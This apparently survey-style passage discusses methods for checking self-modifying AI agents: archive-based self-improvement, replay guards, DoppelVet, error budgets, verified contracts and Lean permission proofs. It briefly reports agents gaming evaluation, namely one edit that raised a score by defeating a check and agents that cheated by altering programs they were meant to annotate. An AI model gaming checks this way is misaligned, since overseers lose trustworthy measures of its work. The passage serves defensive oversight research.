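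The system builds an archive of agents, starting with one coding agent. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive. That agent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Its benchmark score affects how often the system picks it for further changes.

A new agent doesn't have to match its parent's score to stay in the archive, because a weaker agent may lead to a better one later. The system therefore requires a new version to preserve only its predecessor's ability to keep editing code.

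Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real Python projects, rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The underlying models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, didn't change, so the gains came from the code around them. There may still be negative flips, tasks that the earlier version solved and the later one fails, which the averages don't show.

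Zhang and colleagues also report an edit that raised an agent's score by defeating a check. The agents couldn't change the code that manages the archive, but that protection didn't cover every check.

Later systems leave even less time to test an edit. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent called Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task.

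### Replaying earlier cases

Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, the guard in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* requires each change to preserve earlier successes. When an agent fails at something, it writes a new rule for itself in ordinary language. The guard then replays up to three past failures and up to two sessions that went well on at least one measure, now with the new rule in force. Each session has several scores between 0 and 1, for example for completing the task and for using tools correctly. The guard applies this test:

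```
keep the rule if
    the target score rises by at least 0.05 on some past failure, and
    no score falls by 0.05 or more on any replayed session
```

The second condition resembles relative correctness, but it covers at most five recorded sessions and allows small losses. A result near the limit can also be due to chance.

Across 16 test runs, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the guard kept 1,244. Replay led to 383 of the rejections. In 211 of these, the rule had helped with the failure that prompted it but made something else worse. A gate that checked only the original failure would have kept all 211. The true number of harmful rules may be higher, since the guard replayed so few successful sessions.

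When replay isn't possible, the guard keeps a rule if the failure becomes rarer over the next three sessions, without checking for damage elsewhere. In the four runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the guard had to rely on this weaker test and rejected no rules.

Rules that pass individually can also do harm together. In one run, the agent at first scored 0.017 higher on tasks than an identical agent without the guard or any new rules. After its collection grew from an average of 13 rules to 70, it scored 0.016 lower. The guard re-tests the whole collection on stored cases, but it reacts only when the score on a single case falls by at least 0.05, so it could miss a small loss spread over many tasks.

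Agents with the guard had higher average task scores in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. The researchers didn't test agents that kept every rule they wrote, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the guard rather than the rules.

### Updates with the same score

Two updates can earn the same score and still differ in important ways. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to reach a destination in a small simulated world without disturbing some sushi. Four updates earned the same reward in the same number of steps, but two of them disturbed the sushi. A gate that checks only reward and step count must accept all four or reject all four. In the terms used earlier for programs, the state of the sushi isn't an observable variable.

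DoppelVet deals with this in three steps:

1. It searches for an alternative update that looks identical to the existing gate but leads to visibly different behaviour.
2. It runs the proposed update and the alternative from the same starting state.
3. A language model judges whether the proposal is riskier than the alternative. It does this twice, with the two runs in a different order each time, and DoppelVet averages the results.

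If DoppelVet finds no suitable alternative, it leaves the agent unchanged.

The researchers tested it on 464 simple programs in simulated worlds of this kind. Each program went through ten rounds of updates, and the researchers counted how many ever became less safe than they had been at the start:

| Gate | Worse at some point | Worse at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and number of steps | 30.39% | 7.76% |
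| A language model judging the update alone | 10.78% | 4.74% |
| Four language-model critics judging the update alone | 6.68% | 3.88% |
| DoppelVet | 0.43% | 0.00% |

The count fell from 141 programs to two, and DoppelVet also kept about 90 percent of the safe updates. The improvement was much smaller for customer-service agents. They broke a rule in 40 of 176 conversations when the original gate selected their memories, and in 34 when DoppelVet did.

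DoppelVet normally compares the proposed update with another possible update, not with the old version. If both are harmful, the proposal may pass because it is no worse than the alternative. Duan and colleagues note that preferring one update to another doesn't certify that either is safe.

In one experiment, researchers compared customer-service agents with and without a new memory. Nine language models had to tell harmful memories from harmless ones. When the models judged each memory alone, a harmful one had a 68 percent chance, on average, of receiving a higher risk score than a harmless one. With the comparison, that chance rose to 83 percent. However, the researchers used only comparison runs in which the agent had behaved safely, so the result doesn't show what happens when the old version has the same fault.

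### Limiting the risk over many edits

None of these gates limits the chance of accepting a bad update over a long series, as the error budget of Wu and colleagues does. With a total budget of 5 percent, one of their schedules permits this risk of error on proposal number k:

```
0.05 / (k × (k + 1))
```

The risk starts at 2.5 percent, as in the earlier example that halved it each time, but falls more slowly and is still about 0.045 percent at the tenth proposal. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel in the sum, and the total never exceeds 5 percent.

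The gate should accept a new version only if its average score is higher than the current one's. If the gate makes no mistakes, and the score and the kind of data stay the same throughout, each version scores higher than the one before, so the last scores higher than the first. Wu and colleagues credit earlier work on medical software by Jean Feng and colleagues, who in 2021 studied how a series of updates, each only slightly worse than the last, can lead to a gradual decline.

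In their main practical test, Wu and colleagues trained a network to sort images into 100 classes and let the gate judge two updates. For each one, they drew 25,000 images at random from a fixed collection, allowing repeats, and counted those that only one version classified correctly:

| Update | Only the new version right | Only the old version right | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,941 | 954 | Accept |
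| 2 | 401 | 405 | Reject |

On a separate set of images, the first update raised accuracy from 65.4 to 77.4 percent. But the 954 images in the first row, almost 4 percent of the draws, are negative flips. The certificate covers only the average, so it doesn't limit how many images the new version gets wrong that the old version got right.

Simulation results for the budget are mixed. In one simulation of 2,000 series of proposed updates, 76.5 percent of the series had at least one update that a quick screening test accepted even though it wasn't an improvement. The full method never accepted such an update, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. A simpler gate that allowed a 5 percent risk on every proposal also made no mistakes, and it needed fewer comparisons than the full method.

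In other simulations, the budget reduced the share of series with a mistake from 3–4 percent to at most 0.2 percent. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented involved accepting updates that made no difference, and final performance was lower because the gate missed more real improvements. Wu and colleagues calculate that their test had a 28.7 percent chance of accepting one modest improvement at a permitted risk of 5 percent, and a 4.6 percent chance at the risk permitted for the tenth proposal.

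### Contracts on what the agent returns

A formal contract can cover every input, including those no test has tried. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write agents as Dafny programs, and accepts an agent only if Dafny's verifier proves that the agent's output always meets a contract the user supplies.

Nobody can prove in advance what a language model will return, so a trusted checker tests each answer against a contract for that call before the agent uses it. If the answer fails, the agent can query the model again, and if no answer passes, it uses a fallback that the verifier has already approved. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the model's weights and still holds after further training.

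Banerjee and colleagues report no contract violations on any of four kinds of task. One was to add the annotations that Dafny needs to verify a program. In earlier studies, some agents had cheated by changing the program itself, so the contract required agents to leave the program unchanged. The new agents succeeded on 97.0 percent of the programs, against 86.9 percent for the best competing method. On airline customer service, where the contract ruled out breaches of company policy, they completed 52.6 percent of the tasks. An agent can meet its contract and still fail at its task, for example by using the fallback every time.

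The payment program shows how output contracts differ from relational ones. In this example, the output contract requires the amount paid to be between 0 and the balance, which is 200. The relational contract requires the new version to pay the same as the old one on all requests up to 100.

| Request | Old version pays | New version pays | Output contract | Relational contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
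| 40 | 40 | 40 | Holds | Holds |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | Holds | Fails |
| −50 | −50 | −50 | Fails | Holds |

A version that no longer pays customers still meets the output contract, and a version that keeps an existing fault still meets the relational contract. Output contracts don't allow drift, because every version must meet the same contract, but they again require someone to write a specification.

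For some tasks, it's enough to check each finished answer. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built agents that write mathematical proofs for Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The agents can rewrite their own methods for finding proofs, but a program they can't edit checks every proof in Lean. An edit can therefore make the agents worse at finding proofs, but it can't get a wrong proof accepted. After 15 generations, the best agent solved 45.1 percent of 244 test problems, up from 12.7 percent for the first agent, though the rate didn't rise with every generation.

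### Proofs about permissions

Researchers have also proved properties of the code that decides what an agent may do. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a program for running agents, itself written in Lean. If someone edits this program in a way that breaks one of the proved properties, it no longer compiles. Three of the properties are:

- An agent's file tools can't use a path that leads out of the agent's own directories.
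- An agent that starts another agent can't give it more permissions than it has itself.
- A program that an agent writes as a new tool for itself can directly use only approved operations.

The researchers state what each proof does not cover. The first, for example, covers the text of a file path but not symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations. L3M checks these links as it runs.

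The second property resembles refinement, since the new agent's permissions are a subset of the old one's. It also holds for any agents that the new one starts. However, it relates an agent to its helpers, and a person can still give an agent wider permissions later.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) compares successive versions of a program directly, though only for toy programs. Each program combines true-or-false inputs with operators such as AND and OR, and an agent repairs the program by changing the operators it is allowed to change. With eight inputs, the agent could produce 81 different functions under the old permissions and 2,187 under wider ones.

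Lu then gave the agent a better search method without changing its permissions. The average number of attempts it needed fell from 1,094 to about 10, but it could still produce only the same 2,187 functions. On a benchmark with a limited number of attempts, either kind of update could raise the score, so the score alone doesn't show whether an agent has become more efficient or gained new abilities. Lu proves that an update adds no new solvable tasks if the new version submits only solutions that the old permissions allowed and its checker is no more lenient than the old one.

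### Where a relational proof would help

None of these gates requires a proof that an edited agent behaves like its predecessor. Existing tools could provide one for some parts of an agent:

| Part that changes | Useful relation to the old version | Prospects for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check | The new check allows nothing that the old one refused | Good if the code is short |
| Parser that turns the model's text into commands | Both give the same command for any text the old parser accepted | Reasonable for simple formats |
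| Tool code | Results differ only where a contract allows it | Depends on loops, memory and outside libraries |
| Instructions and memories | The model's decisions are at least as good | None at present |

The choice of relation matters even for a parser. Suppose the old parser rejects the text "pay 40 or maybe 50", and the new one parses it as an order to pay 40. The relation in the table allows this because it covers only text that the old parser accepted. To rule it out, the contract must also require the new parser to reject whatever the old one rejected.

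A proof can sometimes cover code that calls the language model, such as when an agent reorganises the code that assembles the model's instructions. The prover can replace the model with an uninterpreted function, which is assumed only to return the same output for the same input, so it only has to show that both versions send the model the same text. If the model chooses words at random, the random numbers are treated as another input and must also match. But if the edit changes even one word of the instructions, the prover cannot show whether the answers match.

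The improvements that Zhang and colleagues describe fall on both sides of this line. One was a better tool for editing files. A prover might be able to show that, given the same command, the new tool changes no file that the old one would have left alone. Another was a better way to handle long texts, which changes what the model reads, and a third was a review step, which adds new calls to the model. For the last two, a proof could still limit what the agent does with the model's answers, but it couldn't show that the answers are as good as before.
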